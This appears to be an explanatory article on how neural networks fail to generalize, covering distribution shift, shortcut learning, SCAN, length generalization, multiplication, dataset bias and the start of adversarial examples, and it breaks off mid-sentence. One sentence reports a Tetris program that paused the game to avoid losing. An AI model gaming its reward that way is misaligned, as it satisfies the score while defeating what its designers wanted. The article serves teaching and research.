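# How neural networks fail to generalize, and the experiments that show it

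## What counts as a failure to generalize

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as the word "cow". Engineers give the network examples with the right answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs match, so nobody writes the rules by hand. The trained network is called a model. Generalization is how well what a model learned from its training examples carries over to new inputs. The word comes from psychology, and *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) illustrates it with a dog that has learned to sit when its owner says "sit". If the dog also sits when a stranger says it, it has generalized.

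A model that only repeats answers people already have is of little use, so a model's usefulness depends almost entirely on generalization. "Failure" here means any of the several ways generalization can go wrong.

### How a network learns, and how people test it

Training starts from random weights and a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. For numerical outputs the usual loss is the squared difference, averaged over the training examples. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step the other way:

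$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all the derivatives in one backward pass through the network. Then the procedure repeats, often many thousands of times.

*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives a small example, a network with 20 hidden units (intermediate computing elements) trained for 100,000 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.03. Each pass computes the loss and gradients on the training points, records the loss on separate test points, and then updates the weights. The final loss is 0.0105 on the training points and 0.0093 on the test points, so the network does about as well on points it wasn't trained on as on its training points. The weight updates don't use the test points, so good performance on them is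 a by-product of fitting the training points.

Researchers normally divide their data into three sets. They use the training set to determine the weights and the validation set to compare settings, such as the learning rate or the size of the network. They keep the test set for a final measurement, ideally made only once. *Dataset splitting*, a page of University of Cambridge course notes, shows why with an example. A researcher has 1,000 items, trains on 900 and tests on 100. An existing method scores 68% and the researcher's own scores 64%. The researcher then changes some settings, and after eight experiments in all, the new method reaches 77%. With 100 test items, chance alone typically moves a score by about five points either way, so the best of eight scores will tend to overstate how good the method is. The researcher has used the test set as a validation set and no longer has an unbiased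 test score.

### Risk on the training distribution and elsewhere

Let $f$ be the model, $S$ a training set of $n$ examples, and $\ell$ the loss on a single example. The training error is an average that anyone with the data can compute:

$$\hat R_S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Let $P$ be the distribution behind the training examples, that is, how often each combination of input and answer turns up at the source. The risk on $P$ is the loss to expect on a fresh example:

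$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $R_P(f)$ is the probability of a mistake. Because $P$ is unknown, $R_P(f)$ cannot be calculated, but an in-distribution test estimates it using new examples from the same source. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions for a valid estimate: the test data must be independent of the model, the examples must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them.

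Now let $Q$ be some other source: a different hospital, a later year, a new camera. The risk there has the same form,

$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big],$$

and an ordinary test set gives no estimate of it. The difference between $P$ and $Q$ is a distribution shift, and inputs from $Q$ are out-of-distribution. One line of arithmetic separates the ways in which $R_Q$ can come out high:

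$$R_Q(f) = \hat R_S(f) + \big[R_P(f) - \hat R_S(f)\big] + \big[R_Q(f) - R_P(f)\big]$$

If $\hat R_S$ is large, the model has underfitted its training data. The standard example is a straight line fitted to curved data. If $\hat R_S$ is small but the generalization gap, $R_P - \hat R_S$, is large, the model has overfitted. It has fitted its training examples, including their accidental features, and fails an in-distribution test. If $\hat R_S$ and the generalization gap are both small but $R_Q - R_P$ is large, the model passes the usual in-distribution test but fails under distribution shift. Most disputes about neural networks concern this last case, because that test does not detect it.

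Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured how much a classifier's error rises at new sites, using pictures from camera traps, the automatic cameras biologists use to watch wildlife. Their classifier named the wrong animal in 19.06% of new pictures from the training sites and 41.04% of pictures from new sites in the same region. So $R_P$ was about 0.19, $R_Q$ was about 0.41, and the shift added 0.22. The two groups of sites had a similar mix of species, so a difference in that mix probably does not explain the rise.

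Theory helps with the generalization gap but hardly at all with shift. A classical result holds that if the set of functions a learner can choose from is not too flexible, then with enough examples the training error is close to $R_P$ with high probability, whatever $P$ is. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, modern networks can express so many functions that these bounds become vacuous. The networks often generalize well in-distribution anyway. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) finds no general guarantees for out-of-distribution performance. This is because $Q$ may consist entirely of inputs that $P$ never produces, in which case $R_P = 0$ is compatible with any value of $R_Q$.

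Shifts also differ in which part of the distribution changes. A distribution factors into how common each input is and which answer is right for it, $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$. Under covariate shift only $P(x)$ changes, so each input keeps the same right answer. Under label shift only $P(y \mid x)$ changes. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. Under full shift both factors change. It is fairest to blame a model for its errors under covariate shift, because when the same input has one right answer in training and another at test, it is not clear what the model should have done.

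### Cows on grass, camels on sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that learns to tell cows from camels using images in which most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts.

Suppose a training set has 500 photographs of cows, all on grass, and 500 of camels, all on sand. One rule labels a picture "cow" if the animal is a cow, and another does so if the background is grass. Both rules label all 1,000 pictures correctly. They also score 100% on an in-distribution test, where cows are again on grass and camels on sand. In a second test of 1,000 pictures, background and animal are unrelated, with 250 pictures of each combination. The animal rule still gets all 1,000 right, but the background rule gets only the 250 cows on grass and the 250 camels on sand right, so it scores 50%, which is no better than chance.

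These are not even the only candidates. The training pictures leave two combinations without an answer, cows on sand and camels on grass, and a rule can go either way on each. That makes four rules with a perfect training score:

| Answers "cow" when | Training | Cows on sand | Camels on grass | Background unrelated to animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the animal is a cow | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
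| the background is grass | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| either is true | 100% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| both are true | 100% | 0% | 100% | 75% |

With $k$ unseen combinations there would be $2^k$ such rules, and real photographs differ in far more than two respects. Even after a million more photographs of cows on grass from the same source, the four rules would still fit the data equally well. Averaged over the four rules, accuracy on the unseen combinations is exactly 50%. This is a simple case of the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that without prior knowledge, and averaged over all possible distributions, no learner generalizes better than any other.

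If a tenth of the cows stood on sand and a tenth of the camels on grass, the background rule would score only 90% in training, and the two rules would have different losses. Arjovsky and colleagues use a subtler signal, which is whether a link varies between sets of pictures. In their example, 80% of cows stand on grass in one set and 90% in another, so the link between cows and grass should be discarded. Their method depends on such variation, an assumption that *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) makes explicit, so it can't rule out the link if every cow in every set stands on grass.

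Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner reach one solution rather than others that fit the training data equally well. It can come simply from the scale of the inputs. Suppose a tiny network adds up an animal cue and a background cue, each multiplied by a weight, and answers "cow" if the sum is positive and "camel" if it is negative. A cow fills less of a picture than a field does, so let the animal cue have size 0.01 and the background cue size 1, the scales that *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) uses in a synthetic version of the problem. In training, the two cues always agree. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the size of its cue, so if both weights start at zero, the background weight $w$ grows 100 times as fast as the animal weight, which stays at $0.01w$. When the network is then shown a cow on sand, the animal cue contributes $0.01 \times 0.01w =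 0.0001w$ towards "cow" and the background cue contributes $w$ towards "camel", so the network answers "camel". Gradient descent reached this solution even though weights that ignore the background would also have fitted the training pictures perfectly.

Gradient descent is one of several sources of inductive bias. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) also lists the architecture, the training data and the loss function. The paper uses the term "shortcut" for a decision rule that passes the standard test but fails under the conditions people care about, like the rule about grass. A related and broader term, "underspecification", means that many different models reach the same test score, so you can't tell from the score which of them training will produce.

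### Failure by whose standard

Calling the background rule a failure assumes that the training labels referred to animals. Someone who wanted to sort photographs into grassland and desert could have used the same 1,000 pictures and renamed the two labels, and for that person the animal rule would be the failure. The data don't determine which rule is correct. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". They add that networks do generalize. The background rule generalizes very well, for instance to empty meadows, but not in the way the network's designers intended.

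So a result counts as a failure only if someone has specified which distribution $Q$ matters and which answers are right on it. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that the same applies to successes. A high score on animal photographs supports the claim "this system recognizes animals" only with further assumptions, such as that the photographs represent what people mean by recognizing animals.

A critic can always find some test distribution $Q$ on which a model does badly, so Geirhos and colleagues count a failure only when there is a well-defined intended solution. Testing a model on white noise after training it on photographs is a distribution shift, but noise has no right answer, so no response to it counts as a mistake. The requirement is hard to meet for complex problems. Geirhos and colleagues concede that people mostly cannot write down the intended solution to these, which is why people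 turn to machine learning. Researchers also judge generalization by different standards, so the same model can satisfy some of them and disappoint others. Hupkes and colleagues found that some ask whether a model will work in practice, some ask whether it generalizes as a human would, and others care about correctness for its own sake or about fairness between groups of people.

### Four ways in which a language model learns

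For a language model the training distribution is not a single thing, because the model learns in stages.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model learns to predict text, usually the next word or piece of a word, across an enormous collection of writing. The loss measures its prediction errors. Ilievski and colleagues describe this loss as a proxy, since no simple formula captures what people want from the model.

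In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), engineers continue training the model with gradient descent on a smaller set of inputs, each paired with an answer for the model to imitate.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model makes its own attempts instead of imitating given answers. A reward function scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The designers have to express what they want through the reward, which may not capture it. Geirhos and colleagues mention a Tetris program that learned to pause the game to avoid losing.

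With in-context learning (ICL), the user puts examples or facts in the prompt, and the model uses them in its answer. The model's weights don't change, so the examples or facts have no effect once they are removed from the prompt.

It can be hard to know what is new to a model, because a question absent from the fine-tuning data may be common in the pretraining text. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for experiments in which researchers assume that the test data differ from the training data but do not check, sometimes because the developer has not released the training data. This assumption can be wrong. Ilievski and colleagues cite a finding that ChatGPT did surprisingly well on benchmarks from before its release and much worse on later ones, which they attribute to test material in its training data.

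### Catalogues and controlled experiments

One form of evidence about failures is a catalogue of cases where models go wrong. An influential one by Geirhos and colleagues includes a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from, partly by a metal token in the picture. A catalogue shows how widespread the problem is, but it is a poor guide to how often models fail, because people collect the striking cases. It also seldom establishes the cause. For example, a network that misses a cow on a beach may have relied on grass, but the error could also come from the light, pose or distance, which are probably unusual too.

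A controlled experiment varies one cause at a time and holds the rest fixed. Many studies are only partly controlled. Beery and colleagues kept the region and the species constant, but a new site still meant new vegetation, a new viewpoint and sometimes a new type of camera. They also cropped each picture to the animal. The error rate fell to 8.14% at the old sites and 19.56% at the new ones. The rate at the new sites was still more than double, so the scenery outside the crop cannot fully explain the gap.

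Hupkes and colleagues, who classified 619 experiments from 449 papers, rank the sources of a shift by how much control they give the experimenter. With the least control, the experimenter uses two existing bodies of text as they are. With more control, the experimenter splits one body of text on purpose, for instance by putting the longer sentences in the test set, or writes special test items for a model trained on natural text. With the most control, the experimenter generates all the data, producing a controlled dataset in which it is certain which facts or cues were available in training.

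In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) wrote statements in invented words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and tested whether a model could then say how glon compare with femp. Pretraining could not have supplied the answer, and a model that had not been given the statements scored near chance. The researchers gave the same material to some models through fine-tuning and to others in the prompt, so a difference in scores points to how the models learned the facts rather than to the facts themselves. The match was imperfect for the largest datasets, where the prompt held only an eighth of the documents because the models got worse as prompts grew longer. The researchers also suspect that nonsense words disturb a model's reasoning over long prompts, which would affect the prompted models but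 not the fine-tuned ones.

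## Rules, new combinations and longer inputs, 1988 to 2026

Research on generalization has long used invented words, because people can use a new word as soon as they learn it. Someone who has just learned the verb "to dax" also understands "dax twice". Researchers call this compositional generalization, which means handling new combinations of parts after seeing each part in training. The dispute over whether neural networks can do it began in 1988 as an argument about the human mind.

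### The argument from systematicity

In the 1980s many psychologists took up connectionism, the theory that the mind is a network of simple units joined by weighted connections. The older "classical" theory held that the mind operates on symbols, as a computer program does. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), defended the classical theory with an observation about language. No native speaker of English can say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. A tourist with a phrase book is in a different position, and might learn to say "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" with no idea how to put Uncle Arthur's cat on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn call the native speaker's ability systematic, and argue roughly as follows:

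1. Thought is systematic too. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John.
2. This regularity needs an explanation.
3. If thoughts consist of reusable parts, as sentences consist of words, the explanation is easy, because the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement.
4. Connectionist representations do not have parts in this sense, so a network could represent one of the thoughts and not the other.
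5. Therefore the mind is not a connectionist network at the level psychology describes.

They allow that the brain might be a network that implements a symbol system. They also discuss an older argument, that people can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences. Connectionists didn't accept this argument. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leading connectionists, pointed out that people can barely process "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Systematicity is harder to deny because short sentences are enough to show it.

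Most replies went after step 4. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had made numerous attempts to put structured representations into networks. Paul Smolensky proposed one way to do it. Give each thing and each role its own vector, which is a list of numbers, and represent a thought as

$$\text{John}\otimes\text{lover} + \text{girl}\otimes\text{beloved}$$

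where $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. Exchanging John and the girl gives the other thought. As Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, recount, Smolensky accepted that networks need considerable ingenuity to achieve what symbol systems get almost for free.

The argument is about explanation, so it is hard to settle by experiment. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with only four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A speaker who had memorized the list would behave systematically, but memorization would not explain why every speaker knows all four and none knows only three. So a high score on new combinations would not refute Fodor and Pylyshyn. A low score is more informative, because it shows that a particular network, trained in a particular way, is not systematic even in its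 behavior.

### Marcus's identity test

In 1998 the psychologist Gary Marcus published a test simple enough to work through by hand, which he restated in *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020). A multilayer perceptron, a network in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, is trained to copy four-digit binary numbers. The training numbers are 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100, which are all even, so the last digit is always 0.

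| Test input | Correct copy | Typical output |
|---|---|---|
| 1110 | 1110 | 1110 |
| 0110 | 0110 | 0110 |
| 0011 | 0011 | 0010 |
| 1001 | 1001 | 1000 |
| 1111 | 1111 | 1110 |

The network copies new even numbers correctly but turns odd numbers into even ones. The gradient explains why. Let $h_i$ be the activity of hidden unit $i$, $y_4$ the network's last output and $t_4$ the right answer for it. Up to a positive factor, the gradient for the weight from hidden unit $i$ to the last output is

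$$(y_4 - t_4)\,h_i$$

In training $t_4$ is always 0, so every update pushes the last output towards 0. The other output units do learn to copy, but each has its own weights, so their learning does not transfer to the last one. The weights leaving the last input unit keep their random starting values, because their gradients are proportional to that unit's activity, which is also always 0. When a 1 appears in the last place, its signal passes through these untrained weights to an output unit that has learned to stay off. Marcus reports that adding hidden units or layers does not help.

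"Copy the first three digits and write 0" fits the four examples as well as "copy the number" does, just as the rule about grass fits the photographs of cows, so the training data alone don't make this a failure. Marcus judges the network against people, who see at once that the task is copying. He also cites a 1999 experiment in which he and his colleagues found that seven-month-old infants could learn the pattern in "la ta ta" and recognize it in entirely new syllables. He concludes that a robust learner needs operations over variables, such as $f(x)=x$ for any $x$, and recommends combining neural networks with symbolic programs.

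As Marcus acknowledges, whether this conclusion applies depends on how the network receives its input. If a network has a single weight and receives the whole number as one quantity, it learns a weight of 1 from 2 → 2 and 8 → 8, and then copies 15 correctly. A network that used the same weights for every digit would also succeed, because what it learned about the first digit would apply to the last. Most networks that process language reuse their weights across positions, so the comparable test for them is a new word.

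### A new verb in SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced such a test, SCAN, in *Generalization without Systematicity*. A network receives a command in simplified English and must output the corresponding sequence of actions. "Jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump opposite left" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP. The grammar generates 20,910 commands from 13 words, and each command has exactly one correct output, drawn from a set of 6 actions.

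The researchers trained recurrent networks, which read a command word by word and then produce the actions one at a time. They tried 180 configurations and divided the commands into training and test sets in several ways, called splits. In the table, the "overall" network is the configuration that did best across the experiments, and the last column gives the best result from any configuration on that split.

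| Split | Commands in the test set | Overall network | Best on this split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A random 20% of all commands | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Length | Those needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 13.8% | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | Combinations with "turn left", after training on it only alone | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | Combinations with "jump", after training on it only alone | 0.08% | 1.2% |

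The random split is an ordinary in-distribution test, and the networks did not pass it by memorizing whole commands. Even when trained on only 4% of the commands, the overall network got about 93% of the rest right. But it failed on almost all new commands containing "jump", although its training included "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination and "jump" itself made up about a tenth of the training presentations.

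Lake and Baroni explain the gap between "turn left" and "jump" by what the network had to produce in training. The output for "walk left" is LTURN WALK, so the network produced LTURN in many contexts, even when the command did not contain "turn left". It produced JUMP only for the single-word command "jump". The network's internal representations fit this explanation. The vectors for "run" and "look" had a similarity of 0.73, where 1 means the same direction, while the nearest vector to "jump" reached only 0.15. The network did not represent "jump" like the other verbs, so what it had learned about them did not apply to "jump".

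Accuracy rose gradually as the training data included more combinations with "jump". With 8 different combinations, the best network on this split got 38.3% of the others right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. Someone who understood the rule for "twice" would not need 32 examples. Lake and Baroni concede that one could read their result as trivially confirming that training and test data should come from the same distribution. They answer that the training commands contain enough evidence for the rules, and that people who learn such rules do apply them to new cases.

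*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) reports that well-tuned networks with attention, a mechanism for drawing on selected parts of the input, do generalize to some degree on SCAN. SCAN also requires little memory of earlier outputs, so simple models can score well on it. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) dropped the isolated verb and tested new arrangements of well-practised words, such as "jump around right". The networks generalized considerably more often, but according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the researchers still concluded that the networks do not learn compositionally. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters along the whole command, did better than recurrent ones, though their errors were not systematic. Researchers now ask similar questions about language models, such as whether a model can combine two facts it learned separately, or whether reinforcement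 learning prepares it for new combinations better than supervised fine-tuning does.

### Practice in being systematic

Six years later, Lake and Baroni (2023), who had created SCAN, reported that a standard network could pass such tests after the right training. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* describes their method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). It trains a network on a long series of small, different languages, so that the network practices working out a new one from examples.

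They used a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with about 1.4 million weights. In a transformer, attention lets each position in a text draw on information from other positions. They generated 100,000 training episodes, each with its own random grammar. In each episode, the transformer receives a query and up to 14 examples from the new language. Suppose "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. The examples might show that "wif blicket dax" gives green, red, green, and that "kiki" swaps the parts on either side of it. "Wif blicket dax kiki lug" then gives blue, green, red, green. After training, the transformer has to infer each new language from the examples in its input, which is called in-context learning.

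When Lake and Baroni gave 25 people the same kind of task, 80.7% of their answers matched the grammar. Answers sampled from the most systematic of ten trained transformers matched it 82.4% of the time, and that transformer got every query right when it always gave its most probable answer. On SCAN's "jump" split, MLC cut the error rate from 99.27% to 0.22%. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* also supports the approach. Its meta-trained network handled combinations of colors and animals missing from its examples and, like people, did better when the examples came in blocks than when they were mixed.

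The network resembles people partly because the researchers included human-style mistakes in its training answers, at about the rate they had observed in people. A version trained only on correct answers predicted people's responses less well. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that meta-learning will not let a standard network generalize beyond the kinds of episode it practised. Still, they say they "successfully address" Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

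In June 2026 Goodale and Mascarenhas reported tests of the released model. They used the version trained with correct answers because it was the most systematic. They kept the examples from the original evaluation, generated 100 new queries with Lake and Baroni's own code, and ran each query under every assignment of words to colors, which should not affect the model's accuracy. The model answered 51 queries correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some and 25 under none.

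They looked closely at one query of the form "A surround B after B thrice", where B is the color whose word appears in the examples only by itself. The model answered correctly in 46% of the assignments, but in only 16% of those where B was yellow. Shuffling the examples, as Lake suggested, raised the overall figure to 64%. If answers that follow another possible reading of the query also count as correct, the overall figures are 70% without shuffling and 86% with it.

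The model also failed a version of Marcus's identity test. In training, each function had produced between two and eight circles. The model could not learn a function that repeats a color nine times or one that copies it once. It failed outside the training range even when the right answer was among the examples in its input. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new models without functions that produce four circles, those models did not reliably handle such functions either.

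These tests are not equally fair. Nine repetitions lie outside the practiced range, where Lake and Baroni had already said that their method does not work. That objection does not apply to length four, which lies between practiced lengths, or to the 100 queries, which use the same three functions and the same examples as the original test. A learner that had acquired the rules should not depend on which color is yellow. Goodale and Mascarenhas suspect that people would do better than the model on their queries, but they did not test this and say that the proponents of MLC should. People were wrong about a fifth of the time on the original queries. The match with human accuracy holds for the queries Lake and Baroni used, but the new results count heavily against the broader claim of systematic behavior. Fodor and Pylyshyn also demanded an explanation of why minds are systematic, which neither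 set of scores can provide.

### Longer inputs

MLC did not improve results on SCAN's length split, where the error rate stayed at 100%. Length generalization, which means applying a procedure to longer inputs than those in training, has become a research topic of its own. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which models of every size tested, from 50 million to 3 billion weights, learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones. Training on 30-digit numbers did allow some success with 60-digit ones.

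One possible cause of failure on longer inputs is the way a transformer keeps track of order. Attention by itself ignores a word's position, so designers usually add a position encoding. A model that learns a separate vector for each position has no useful vector for position 50 if its training inputs ended at position 40. Other encodings represent the distance between words. Rotary encoding (RoPE), the industry standard, rotates a word's vectors by an angle that depends on its position, while ALiBi lowers the attention between words that are far apart. Some models have no explicit encoding but can still recover some information about order, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones.

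Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, separated unfamiliar positions from unfamiliar distances. They kept every sequence at 256 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and trained small transformers to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25. All the models did well within that range. At other delays accuracy fell even though every position was familiar, which shows that unfamiliar positions are only part of the problem. Models with RoPE did worst and models with no position encoding did best, in line with earlier findings on length. Training on a wider range of delays extended the range over which the models succeeded, but less than proportionally. These were eight-layer models on an artificial task, so the results are not a reason to remove position encodings from large language models.

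The task matters as well. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, shifted their training examples around so that every position received training, and still found a sharp division:

| Task | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Nearly perfect at twice the training length |
| Find the most frequent item | Strong |
| Sort a list | Strong at length 50 after training on lengths up to 35 or more |
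| Copy a list without repeats | Perfect at length 50 after training on lengths up to 40 |
| Copy a list with repeats | Fails |
| Add two numbers | No better than chance |
| Say whether the number of 1s is odd or even (parity) | No better than chance |

When a list has no repeated letters, a transformer can copy it using a method that works at any length. To continue the copy "a c d b > a c", it can find the earlier "c" and output the letter that followed it, "d". In a list with repeats, such as "a b a a b", an "a" may precede either letter, so the model has to keep track of its position and count to the matching place. Zhou and colleagues express this difference in RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations resemble what a transformer layer can do. It has no loops, and its programs can compare positions or move to the next one but cannot do other arithmetic on them. They conjecture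 that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs when a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on short inputs.

They tested the conjecture by changing the format of the hard tasks. In ordinary addition, the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry from the far end, as in 381 + 619 = 1000. When the model writes the answer backwards, each carry depends only on digits it has already processed. The researchers also put matching letters in front of corresponding digits so the model could find them without counting. With both changes, most models trained on sums of more than 40 digits could do 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries. The model did better at parity when it wrote down a running result after each 1. Writing out steps does not always help, though. When the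 task was to find the most frequent item, a format that needed a more complicated program made results worse.

The conjecture predicts well but does not explain how training finds the program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) objects that a large transformer with random starting weights mixes many computations together, so a short program might exist without being easy to learn. According to Yang and colleagues, other researchers proved a version of the conjecture in 2025, but they assumed an idealized learner and did not determine how long the training examples must be.

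Yang and colleagues prove that there is no general way to compute, from a limit on a program's size, a training length that guarantees perfect learning. Their proof concerns C-RASP, a relative of RASP-L that can count. If such a length could be computed, one could decide whether any two C-RASP programs accept the same strings by comparing them on every string up to that length. No procedure can decide this, even for programs only two operations deep, because it would also decide whether any given polynomial equation has whole-number solutions, which is known to be impossible. The result carries over to transformers with two or more layers.

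A bound exists for transformers that round numbers to a fixed precision, as real ones do, but it grows exponentially with the size of the program. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) likewise proves that if two fixed-precision transformers give the same outputs on all strings up to a certain length, they also do so on all longer ones. These results cover the worst case for perfect learning, and a particular task such as sorting can be far easier.

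Some methods help models handle longer problems. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) runs the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer problems, and reports better results than its baselines on tasks that include addition and parity. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a model solves Sudoku puzzles in segments and summarizes as it goes, so the total reasoning can grow by orders of magnitude while each segment stays about as long as in training. This mostly avoids the need for length generalization. The same paper says that handling much longer inputs reliably remains hard, even with carefully tuned position encodings.

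### Multiplication

Multiplication tests both new combinations and longer inputs. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and ChatGPT 55%. They then fine-tuned the older GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems up to a certain size. It was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. It still failed on larger problems after training on written-out steps, and after a far longer training run that cost $50,000.

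Dziri and colleagues describe a calculation as a graph of small steps. For 7 × 49, the steps include 7 × 9 = 63, carrying the 6, and 7 × 4 + 6 = 34. They found that models did better when these partial calculations had appeared in training, and concluded that the models match pieces of remembered calculations instead of learning the method. A model can also get the last digit of a product right without doing the full multiplication, because that digit depends only on the last digits of the two factors. They also argue that errors compound. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 100-step calculation comes out right only about 37% of the time.

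The 2023 scores are now history, and Zhou and colleagues' results on counting and sorting show that transformers can learn some procedures that carry over to longer inputs. Later work on multiplication has asked a narrower question, why training on answers alone fails. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers without writing any steps. It got fewer than 1% of the products right, and so did a twelve-layer version. Number the digits of the factors $a$ and $b$ from the right, starting at 0. Column $k$ of the multiplication then has the total

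$$T_k = a_0b_k + a_1b_{k-1} + \dots + a_kb_0 + \lfloor T_{k-1}/10 \rfloor$$

where the last term is the carry from the column before (zero for the first column) and missing digits count as 0. The last digit of $T_k$ is $c_k$, digit $k$ of the product. The model learned the digits at the two ends and eventually $c_2$, but never $c_3$ to $c_6$, which depend on many pairs of digits at once. Its loss on these stopped falling during training. This differs from GPT-3's failure in *Faith and Fate*: GPT-3 fitted its training problems and broke down on larger ones, while the small transformer underfitted the problems it trained on.

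The same two-layer transformer could do the task, reaching 100% accuracy when Bai and colleagues trained it on examples with written steps and removed a few more steps in each round until none were left. Its attention had learned to store products of digit pairs and retrieve them later. Another model succeeded without written steps when the researchers added a second training goal, predicting the column total $T_k$. Without these aids, the model lacked an inductive bias towards the right intermediate quantities.

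*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (October 2026) also trains small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers without written steps, and finds that separators make the carries learnable. The paper calls multi-digit multiplication "brittle even for frontier models", but the studies it cites for this date from 2019 and 2025. Bai and colleagues note that some proprietary models solve such problems, possibly with tools. Both papers study multiplication in one pass through the network, so their results are little evidence about models that can write out the steps or use a calculator.

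## Image classifiers outside their test sets, 2011 to 2026

Experimenters know exactly which commands are missing from SCAN's training set, but nobody can list what is missing from a million photographs. Computer vision researchers therefore had to find out by experiment what a high score meant. Their most influential benchmark is ImageNet, whose standard version has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The winner's error rate in the yearly ImageNet competition, with five guesses per picture, fell from about 26% in 2011 to about 2% in 2017. Some people called such classifiers "superhuman", according to *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019).

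### Name that dataset

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a classifier to identify which of twelve well-known datasets a picture came from, using 1,000 pictures from each. It was right 39% of the time, compared with about 8% if all twelve had been fair samples of the visual world. With only pictures of cars, from five datasets, it scored 61% against a chance level of 20%, so the datasets differed in more than their choice of subjects. For example, one collection favored cars seen from the side, and another had many racing cars.

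In "Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" (2011), Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a car classifier on each of six datasets and tested every classifier on all six. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the pictures with cars above the rest. The mean score was 53.4% when training and test pictures came from the same dataset and 27.5% when they came from different ones.

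Earlier classifiers could tell which dataset an image came from, but they used hand-designed features and datasets that were small by later standards. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, found the same effect with modern neural networks and three huge, varied collections of web pictures. Their network named the right collection 84.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. As a control, they randomly split one collection into three parts and trained a network to tell the parts apart. The network could memorize its training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. The 84.7% therefore reflects real differences between the collections, although people find these hard to see. Moving a classifier from one dataset to another is a distribution shift even when both contain ordinary photographs of the same things.

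### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give a wrong answer of their choice. The changes they found were too small to see, yet they made the network label a school bus "ostrich". Such altered pictures are called adversarial examples. Many also fooled other networks, including some trained on different pictures, so the failure was not specific to one network's weights.

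Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple way to make them. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the picture $x$:

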